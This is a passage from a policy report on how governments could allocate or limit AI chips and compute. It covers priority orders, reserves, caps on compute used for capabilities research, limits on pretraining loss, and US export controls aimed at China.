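A House bill would extend the Act to September 2031 and narrow Title I. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the President could use the priority power only to address a formally declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart by August. The new condition would stop officials from using Title I in an ordinary contract dispute. It would do less to restrain the President, because a President can declare a national emergency alone and dozens of such declarations are already in force.

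### Crisis powers in Europe

The EU Chips Act of 2023 gives the European Commission a similar power, but only during a declared crisis. Member states must first agree, by qualified majority, that a serious shortage of chips threatens critical sectors such as health, energy or defence. The crisis stage lasts up to a year, and member states can extend it. While it lasts, the Commission can demand information from companies, buy chips on behalf of member states and, as a last resort, issue priority orders at a fair price. These orders override a supplier's existing contracts, and the supplier is not liable for the resulting delays.

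The Commission can send priority orders only to plants with a special status under the Chips Act, or to companies that agreed to accept them in return for public money. These plants do not make leading AI chips, so the power could help a hospital supplier or a carmaker that runs short of ordinary chips, but it would hardly help a European AI laboratory that wanted Nvidia chips. It is much harder to misuse than the American law, but also much less useful for AI. The EU does not appear to have activated the power.

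In September 2025 the Dutch government used a national law, the Goods Availability Act of 1952, to control major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips. The order did not redirect any chips to Dutch buyers. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which handles a different stage of production. This left carmakers short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November.

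### First call for domestic buyers

Priority orders put one government ahead of everyone else. The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks proposed in 2025, would instead have put all American buyers ahead of buyers in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Before exporting advanced AI chips to those countries, a seller would have had to certify that American customers had been offered the chips first, that it had no backlog of American orders, and that it was not giving foreign buyers better prices.

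The backlog condition would have been the strictest part of the bill. When American demand exceeds supply, a seller always has a backlog, so the bill would effectively have banned exports during any shortage and otherwise only added paperwork. Supporters, who included some of Nvidia's large American customers, thought it unreasonable to sell scarce chips to a rival while American companies waited. Nvidia replied that its foreign sales did not deprive American customers of anything. That is most plausible for older or weaker chips that Americans do not want, but less plausible when those chips need the same factory capacity, memory or packaging as the chips Americans do want.

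The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but the White House and Nvidia opposed it and negotiators left it out of the final law that December. Part of the idea survives in the licensing rule that BIS issued in January 2026, which requires exporters of certain chips to China to certify that American buyers have enough supply. The bill's main weakness was that it treated all American buyers alike. It gave them the right to buy chips without lowering their price, so it would have helped the richest developers more than universities.

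### Production quotas and a compute reserve

Sastry and colleagues describe two ways to slow AI development as a whole by controlling the supply of chips. Under a production quota, governments would limit how many AI chips manufacturers could make each year. Under a compute reserve, a government would buy new chips at the market price and release them in stages, for example by initially filling only 50% of each customer's order. A priority order, by contrast, moves chips between users without reducing the number in use.

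A quota is cheaper for the government, but it would make chips scarcer and more expensive. Manufacturers would earn more on each chip, and the richest developers would outbid the rest. A quota would also need the cooperation of Taiwan and South Korea, where TSMC and Samsung make most advanced chips. China could keep expanding its own production.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge four drawbacks of a reserve. It would cost a great deal, it would push up prices, the chips would lose value in storage, and it would give its operator enormous power over who could develop AI. A simple calculation shows how large the first and third could be. Suppose chip sales are $100 billion a quarter and grow 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent growth in computing power sold. The reserve buys every chip, releases half at once and holds the other half for six months. Sales two quarters earlier were only 63%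 of today's, so the share of a quarter's output that reaches users is:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.63 ≈ 0.82

After a sharp drop in the first two quarters, users would get about 18% fewer chips than without the reserve. Their supply would still grow 2.5-fold a year, so the reserve would set the field back by less than three months in total. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that efficiency improves sixfold a year. At that rate, developers could make up for the missing chips with about six weeks of improvements in their methods. To slow growth for longer, the reserve would have to hold back a larger share every quarter.

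The reserve would hold about $90 billion of chips at any time. If chips lose 30% of their value in a year, each quarter's $50 billion of withheld chips would lose about $8 billion before release. A shortage might raise prices enough to offset this loss, but then customers would bear the cost instead of taxpayers.

A reserve could be more useful as insurance than as a brake. Dodge mentions a "Strategic Semiconductor Reserve" that would hold chips against future shortages, as governments do with oil. AI chips suit this less well because they become outdated in storage, while oil is just as useful after five years. Existing law would allow only a small reserve. Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the President buy critical technology for government use or resale, but only to strengthen domestic industry, and the fund that pays for these purchases can normally carry no more than $750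 million from year to year. At $25,000 each, that would buy 30,000 chips.

The reserve operator's power over buyers would be the hardest drawback to fix. Every developer would depend on the same office for its chips, and a government willing to threaten a company over the terms of one contract could also threaten one by delaying its chips. Fixed release rules, such as giving every customer the same percentage, would limit that power, but they would also prevent the reserve from favouring safety research or refusing a dangerous buyer. Legislators would have to decide which risk worried them more.

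## Limiting the share of compute used to develop stronger AI

A quota or a reserve applies to chips before developers get them. A government could instead let companies keep all their chips but limit the share of their compute they use to develop stronger models. The July 2026 open letter from frontier AI employees asked for tools to pace development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for the leading developers to slow down together, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

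The most detailed proposals come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. On 10 November, Lifland argued that companies should begin with verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), regular audited reports of how they divide their compute. A week later, Larsen and Dean described how a company would produce these disclosures. They also proposed capping capabilities research, meaning work that makes models stronger, at 15% of a company's compute and using the freed compute for customers and safety.

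### How a company would account for its compute

Larsen and Dean's procedure has six parts:

1. **Logging.** The company records every workload in a database, with its chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Research entries also link to the code and data, and to any AI agents the job started. Entries for customers' requests note whether the company will train on the results.
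2. **Conversion.** Staff convert hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents.
3. **Classification.** AI systems and human reviewers sort the workloads into capabilities and non-capabilities work.
4. **Idle chips.** The company estimates how much compute did nothing, because chips were spares, broken or newly delivered.
5. **Publishing.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the split, its method, its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random.
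6. **Auditing.** An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

The conversion ratios need to be published because no single ratio suits every task. A newer chip may do the work of three H100s on one task and five on another, so a company could make its research appear to use less compute by running it on chips whose ratio understates their performance on that research.

Larsen and Dean want companies to put the disclosure first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial filings or another channel where a false statement carries real liability. Lifland considers publication desirable but not essential, since auditors could verify a limit without it. A public report, unlike a confidential one, would let competitors see whether a company was keeping its promise to slow down.

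### The example split and the 15% cap

Larsen and Dean illustrate the idea with an invented company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
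| Non-capabilities research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the example, the share of compute counted towards capabilities, including customer use that feeds into training, falls from 66% to 20%. Customers receive 32 of the 46 percentage points freed, and misuse checks and non-capabilities research get seven each. The proposed cap is stricter and would lower the share to 15%.

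Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI research on AI, by a year. The formula Tadepalli used for Anthropic's acceleration provides a rough check. In it, software progress depends on research compute raised to the power 0.45. Cutting that compute from 66% to 15% divides it by 4.4, and 4.4 to the power 0.45 is about 1.95, so software would improve about half as fast. A company would then take about two years to make one year's progress. The slowdown could be greater, because AI agents that do research would also have to run on the capped compute.

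A percentage cap also allows more research as a company buys chips. If its fleet grows 2.5-fold a year, 15% of the fleet will equal 66% of the original fleet after about 19 months. At the fourfold growth that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2025, this would take 13 months. The company would still have less research compute than it would without the cap, but a legislator who wanted to hold research compute steady would have to lower the percentage every year or cap the number of chips.

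Larsen and Dean do not expect a year's delay to be enough to keep AI systems under human control. They would use the delay to negotiate something more durable, such as an international agreement. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail of their plan.

### How far an audit error could stretch the cap

Larsen and Dean think their basic method would not hold up if companies tried to cheat. They argue that auditors could still limit the error to about 6% by taking further measures.

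How much that matters depends on what the 6% is a share of. A company with one million H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Epoch AI's central estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025, could use 150,000 for capabilities research under a 15% cap. If 6% of all its compute escaped the audit and went into such research, the true figure would be:

150,000 + 0.06 × 1,000,000 = 210,000

That is 40% over the cap. If the 6% is instead a share of the capabilities figure, the company would reach only 159,000.

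On the less favourable reading, the hidden 60,000 chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 35% of peak speed, enough for a secret training run above the reporting threshold in California and New York. A regulator could allow for the error by setting the official cap at 9%. This would keep the true share below 15% but would also cut honest companies' permitted research by two-fifths.

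### What counts as capabilities research

Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also makes models safer. This includes experiments on algorithms, producing and filtering training data, training stronger models, and running models internally to help with any of these. They acknowledge many edge cases.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set out requirements for such a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies rename or rearrange their work to avoid the label. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree on how much it contributes to AI progress.

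The simplest definition that meets these conditions would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one because they want companies to still be able to use compute to improve safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They would exclude, among other things, "narrow" safety work and "narrow" product development, but would drop those exclusions if they proved too hard to judge.

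Westover and Sheffield would rather wrongly count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. If a regulator wrongly counts a harmless project, the company loses some compute for that project, but wrongly exempting a useful kind of capabilities research gives every company a reason to move more compute into it. A small gap in the definition could then become a large one. They are willing, though, to ignore activities that use very little compute.

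A strict definition can hamper safety research. The Stanford team that won an Alignment Project grant is testing a training method that may be both more predictable and faster. Under Larsen and Dean's definition, a company doing the same work would probably have to count it against the cap, where it would compete with experiments unrelated to safety. The publication rule that Lifland and colleagues suggested for safety compute would avoid the need to judge which work counts, because companies would have little reason to use that compute for secret improvements. But published improvements could help every other developer, including foreign ones.

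### What Anthropic has disclosed

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a snapshot of how it divides its compute, along with measurements of the share of its AI research that AI performs and how well the company oversees its AI agents. Anthropic expects all these numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together. It plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor these measures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

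Wheatley reports that Anthropic explained its methods so that other developers could produce the same measurements. That would be a step towards VCAD, but a snapshot covers only one moment. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed going further on one of the three measures by requiring developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

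Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving users. If nearly all of that R&D was capabilities work, capping such work at 15% of total compute would cut the compute it uses by about 70%.

### Objections to a compute cap

**Hidden and rented compute.** Lifland would have auditors confirm that the compute they can see is split between uses as reported, and that the company has no other compute. Renting helps with the second check because cloud providers keep their own records. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, so auditors could compare the companies' reports with their cloud providers' bills.

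Bills would not reveal every kind of borrowed compute. A developer could use a competitor's model for its research through an ordinary customer account. It could also let a friendly customer do research with the developer's model and pass back the results, while the developer logs the compute as serving customers. Larsen and Dean count outside compute among the attacks that worry them most, partly because a company can start doing this without anyone intending to deceive. They want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company does not do it. Executives would then have a reason to investigate their own staff, but probably only if a false statement could lead to serious penalties.

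**Mislabelled work.** Leicht thinks limits on inputs are easy to measure and agree on but fairly easy to game. The 30 published project descriptions are one defence. Because the draw is weighted by compute, splitting a large project into small ones would not make it less likely to appear. If a tenth of the compute labelled as non-capabilities research were really capabilities research, the chance of drawing at least one such project would be:

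1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

Someone would still have to recognise the project from a description the company wrote. The sample would also miss research disguised as customer service, the largest category in the example after the shift. Some customers' contracts forbid the company to keep their transcripts, so auditors could not check by reading those conversations.

American auditors could not inspect competing developers in China. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to imitate and weaker algorithms to steal. Leicht thinks the American lead is large enough that Congress and the White House might accept limits without a deal with China.

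The lead in research compute would nevertheless shrink a great deal. By Epoch AI's central estimates, the five leading American developers together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025, and 15% of that is about 920,000. China's 10% share of the AI compute sold worldwide is roughly 2 million. If Chinese developers devoted half of it to capabilities research, they would together match the five American companies. Their chips are spread among many firms, and many probably serve other purposes, so this comparison overstates the threat from any one company. The reply about copying still matters, because the United States would lose much of its lead under a unilateral cap if Chinese developers can make most of their progress on their own.

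**Efficiency gains within the cap.** A cap on compute does not stop a company from learning to use its compute more efficiently. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks efficiency gains explain a very large part of the recent acceleration, which makes a limit on compute alone less attractive. However, companies find better methods by running experiments, and those experiments would count against the cap. One reason Lifland gives for limiting research, and not just delaying large training runs, is that companies could otherwise keep improving their methods during the delay. They would build up a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements that China could steal or that could produce a burst of progress when training resumed.

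A cap would not stop research that needs little compute, and would encourage more of it. Lifland and colleagues therefore propose that the government measure capabilities directly and adjust the required shares if progress remains too fast.

A company that lost customers, or no longer believed in the slowdown, could move its chips back to research within days. Raising research's share of its compute from 15% to 66% would give its researchers 4.4 times as much. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of AI Futures concede in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that their plan would store up compute in this way. They argue that the delay is still worthwhile unless the later burst does more harm than the extra time does good. Raising the cap in small steps would limit the burst if the company followed the rules.

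### Taking compute from customers instead

Customers gain the most in Larsen and Dean's example. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers whether extra safety research should draw on customers' compute instead. In his economic model, a regulator tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe while limiting both the services customers lose and the delay to any new capability.

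Taking compute from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also postpones the benefits of better models. If those models would greatly improve services for customers, delaying them does more harm than taking compute from customers now. If the improvement would be smaller, the regulator should take compute from capabilities research as well.

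In Gan's main calculation, a company that moves compute from customers to safety research early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule he tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on assumptions about how much safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured well. Gan also limits how long the regulator may delay any capability, so his model does not assess a long slowdown. The model does cast doubt on whether customers should receive most of the compute freed by limiting capabilities research, if the purpose is to make AI safer and not only to slow it down.

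### Limiting pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a minimum pretraining loss for new models. Developers would agree not to train a model below that minimum until they had reached a defined milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. An auditor could check a finished model against the minimum without classifying every project in the company.

The timing matters because OpenAI's pretraining loss has begun to fall much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the change could be a measurement artefact, though he doubts it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its test set is small.

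Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in under five months, compared with nearly three years at the earlier rate. A limit at 0.70 would therefore have to be in place very soon to have any effect.

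Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. He warns that developers could make their loss look worse on purpose. According to Lorica, he also argues that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which creates alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of this kind of cheating. A company could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would need to read the training code and data to find subtler ones. Honest changes, such as training models to predict several tokens at once, could also distort the figure.

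A limit on pretraining loss would not restrict much of what makes models better. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared models with published weights. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores among all such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies followed the same pattern, a loss limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably invest more in other ways of improving their models. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that current pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training.

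A compute cap covers reinforcement learning and experiments as well as pretraining, so it is a better main limit than a loss limit if auditors can make it work. A loss limit would be a useful second check, since a company that reported little capabilities research but achieved a much lower loss would need to explain the improvement. Auditors would still need to account for compute, because a company could train a forbidden model on unmonitored chips.

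Larsen and colleagues would support even a simple version of Pachocki's proposal if a reasonable third party judged compliance, but Pachocki has not said who would do so. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has linked the idea to a White House accord in which developers agreed to set safety standards. For now, either limit would be voluntary, although bills before Congress could let a federal regulator impose one.

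## Using export licences to decide who gets chips

A government can cap research compute only at companies it can audit. To limit developers in a rival country, it has to control what they can buy or rent. The United States does this mainly with export licences. Officials decide who may not have chips and leave the market to allocate them among everyone else.

### When a seller needs a licence

An export licence is official permission to send a particular product to a particular buyer. Most American goods don't need one. For an AI chip, the answer depends on:

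- the item, which BIS defines by performance;
- the destination, meaning the buyer's country and, since 2023, the country where its ultimate parent company has its headquarters;
- the use, such as a data centre that serves Chinese customers;
- the seller's knowledge, because some rules apply only to a seller who knows of a forbidden use or is aware that one is highly likely.

Without the headquarters test, a Chinese company could buy chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. American law also applies to chips made in Taiwan, because the "foreign direct product" rule covers foreign goods made with certain American technology or software.

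When a chip needs an export licence, BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial, a presumption of approval or a case-by-case policy. An administration can therefore change who gets chips without changing which chips need a licence, as the Trump administration did in January 2026.

### The performance limits since 2022

| Date | Main limit | What it was meant to fix |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Performance score of 4,800 and chip-to-chip links of 600 GB/s | China could buy the best training chips |
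| October 2023 | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a performance density of 5.92 | Nvidia was selling fast chips with slower links |
| April 2025 | Licence required for Nvidia's H20, until a reversal in July | A low-TPP chip had very fast memory |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth | Refusals were costing American companies sales to China |
| November 2026 | 12,000,000 TPP serving Chinese customers at one data centre or several linked ones | Chinese companies could rent chips they could not import |

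The 2022 rule covered only chips that met both its performance and link-speed thresholds. Nvidia's A100, then the standard training chip, scored about 5,000 on performance and had links of exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 GB/s and sold the modified chip to China as the A800. It later slowed the H100's links to make the H800 for China, which was just as fast as the H100 at the 16-bit arithmetic used in training.

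The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link test and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without that limit, a buyer could have matched one banned chip by joining several small ones. The rule also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, because chips were reaching China through third parties. It added controls on a lower tier of chips, those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could sell some of these after notifying the bureau.

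Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below every one of these lines. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a chip of 814 square millimetres:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20 had only 15% of the H100's TPP, but TPP doesn't measure memory, and the H20's memory was faster. That made it a good chip for inference, which depends heavily on memory speed.

In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need. The rule targeted Chinese chipmakers, which depended on South Korean suppliers. The following month, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration never enforced.

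### The reversals on the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly on chips it could no longer sell. In July the company said the government had promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

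Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, citing fears that it contained back doors, which Nvidia denied. An export licence permits a sale, but the buyer's government can still block it.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, in return for a 25% share of the proceeds. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 6.7 times that of the H20, and faster memory than either. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s to case-by-case review, and named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so officials seem to have set the limits to fit that chip. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, with a TPP of about 40,000, did not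 qualify.

Besides certifying that American buyers had enough supply, exporters had to have the chips tested by an independent American laboratory. For each product, the total TPP they sent to China could not exceed half of what they had sold to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could have sent 500,000 to China, adding about a quarter to the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that China had by Epoch AI's count.

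Sales have fallen far short of that. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it still made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Export licences had not covered renting computing power through the cloud because BIS did not consider it an export. The agency concluded in 2009 that providing this service fell outside its rules and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

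The November rule keeps most of that position and addresses renting by controlling exports of the hardware. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, but China matters most for AI.

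The rule took effect on 19 November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will take comments until 19 January 2027. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

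Some of the details affect who escapes the rule:

- The control continues after the sale. If a provider bought chips for European customers and later rents them to Chinese companies above the threshold, the change of use itself needs a licence, even if the provider was not part of the original export.
- A server maker cannot avoid the rule by building a small number of American chips into a foreign product, because the usual exemption for small amounts of American content does not apply.
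- Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".
- Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

The penalty for existing data centres is weak. BIS can't take back installed chips, so it threatens to cut off new ones. That threat would worry a growing cloud company much more than one that already has all the chips it needs. BIS may also have trouble in court. Morrison Foerster calls its claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable", and providers could point out that they had relied on the agency's opinions since 2009.

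The recommendation exemption is hard to enforce. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, needs chips for recommendation systems, but it could use the same chips to train a language model, and its cloud provider might not notice.

The rule also seems to leave out data centres inside the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so an American provider that buys chips at home, installs them in Virginia and rents them to a Chinese company would probably need no licence. Officials may accept this because they can inspect a site in Virginia much more easily than one in Johor.

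### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP

At an H100's TPP of about 15,800, the threshold works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At $25,000 each, those chips would cost $19 million. With Blackwell chips, the threshold falls to 300, so a provider could rent four full 72-chip racks to Chinese customers but not five. Executive Order 14110 required owners to report clusters about 130 times as large.

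Even so, 760 H100s are enough to train a large model. Running at 35% of peak speed for 90 days, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took 2.8 million H800 chip-hours. A customer with 760 H800s could have done the same run in about five months.

The calculation is harder for a provider with several sites, because the threshold applies across "linked data centres", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If a provider rents H100s to Chinese companies from sites in three cities, for example, the three sites would count together towards the threshold if they were linked in this way.

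| Site | H100s rented to Chinese companies | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Johor | 500 | 7.9 million |
| Jakarta | 400 | 6.3 million |
| Bangkok | 300 | 4.7 million |
| All three, if linked | 1,200 | 19.0 million |

None of the sites needs a licence by itself, but all three do if the provider links them. The provider could avoid this by renting no more than about 760 chips to Chinese companies, which would mean dropping 440. Or it could keep Johor separate and link only Jakarta and Bangkok, whose 700 chips come to 11.1 million TPP. It could then no longer move work to Johor when the other sites were busy. Morrison Foerster advises providers to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

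Customers can also split their demand among providers. A Chinese developer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers would have 7,000 chips, and no provider would cross the threshold. Training one model across all ten would be slow and difficult, but running a finished model on them would be easy.

### The five countries and the American exemption

The rule's separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who will use the chips. BIS cited a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. BIS also formally scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule and restored the older licence requirements for the countries already on its lists. Stan reports that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new licence rules or Entity List designations.

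A buyer in the five countries is exempt from the country requirement if its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep importing chips for its data centre in Johor while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. The American company would still need a licence to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

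There is a reasonable case for treating American companies better, because US officials can subpoena their records and prosecute their executives. BIS will also learn from the reports where many of the chips go. But this preference hurts local companies that have done nothing wrong and governments that wanted their own cloud industries. Some may turn to Chinese suppliers, although Chinese chips are scarce.

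### Smuggled chips, rented chips and Chinese chips

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded in June 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had probably been smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. A single cluster of 140,000 H100s could perform about 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, but the smuggled chips were scattered among many buyers. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that Chinese dealers had sold at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips in the three months after the H20 restriction.

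Information about renting comes mostly from individual deals. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was getting access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta through an Indonesian telecoms company. At 40,000 TPP each, those chips total 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the new threshold. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend about $6.8 billion on computing capacity abroad that year. If all of it went on H100s at $3 an hour, it would rent about 260,000 of them for the year. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026), BIS issued the November rule without estimating how much computing power Chinese companies were renting. That will make it difficult to judge how much the rule achieved.

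China's production of AI chips is small but growing. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. The 910C has about 80% of the H100's rated speed, so these figures equal about 160,000 and 480,000 H100s. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that the chips Huawei made that year had about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and that the share would fall to 2% in 2027 as Nvidia's chips improved faster.

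Some of Huawei's chips used silicon made outside China. Government officials told CSIS in early 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, that ended up with Huawei. Each of Huawei's 910C chips uses two dies, so this was enough for about a million chips. BIS responded in January 2025 by telling foundries to presume that an advanced chip for an unapproved designer was a restricted AI chip. The November 2026 rule gives foundries and chip packagers fewer ways to rebut that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

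### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

The best evidence that they did is the number of chips China has. Nvidia said in 2023 that China had historically accounted for 20 to 25% of its data centre revenue. China's share of the AI compute sold since 2022 is 10%, even with Chinese chips included. That is about 2 million H100-equivalents, instead of the 4 to 5 million China would have had at its old share. Since the computing power sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, a shortfall of 2 to 2.5 times is equivalent to a delay of nine to twelve months. This estimate is rough because Chinese demand might have grown faster or slower than everyone else's, and smuggled and rented chips would shrink the gap.

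Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, also complained in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model, published in December 2025, says that the model has less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it had less training compute. Developers short of chips have a reason to blame the shortage for other weaknesses too, but a company that wants customers gains little by admitting that its model is behind.

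Critics of the controls point out that Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that they had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. DeepSeek trained V3 on only 2,048 H800 chips and added network capacity to make up for their slow links. Supporters reply that the H800 was legal when Nvidia sold it, so V3 shows the weakness of the 2022 limits. That is a fair answer for V3, but it doesn't explain why the gap has stayed small since the tighter limits of 2023. This is probably partly because companies that are behind can copy methods and learn from the leaders' models, which takes much less compute than discovering the methods did. If so, a chip shortage would affect the quality of the best Chinese model less than the number of customers Chinese companies can serve and experiments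 they can run.

Some argue that the controls backfired by giving Huawei a protected home market. Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. The lost revenue would have helped pay for Nvidia's research, and Chinese programmers who learn Huawei's software may not return to Nvidia's. But the Chinese government was already spending heavily on a domestic chip industry before 2022, and Huawei's small output suggests that it is limited more by factories and memory than by a lack of customers.

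Retaliation has been a clearer drawback. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in 2023, and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half-owned by a listed one, to make evasion harder. Within two weeks China announced sweeping controls on rare earth metals. That November both governments suspended these measures for a year as part of a trade truce.

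The controls have probably deprived Chinese companies of a lot of compute, but the effect on their best models has been much smaller. Repeated changes also weakened the policy. Nvidia had about a year to sell the A800 and H800, and the H20 was on sale for most of the time between early 2024 and its ban in April 2025.

### The chip bills in the 2026 defence bill

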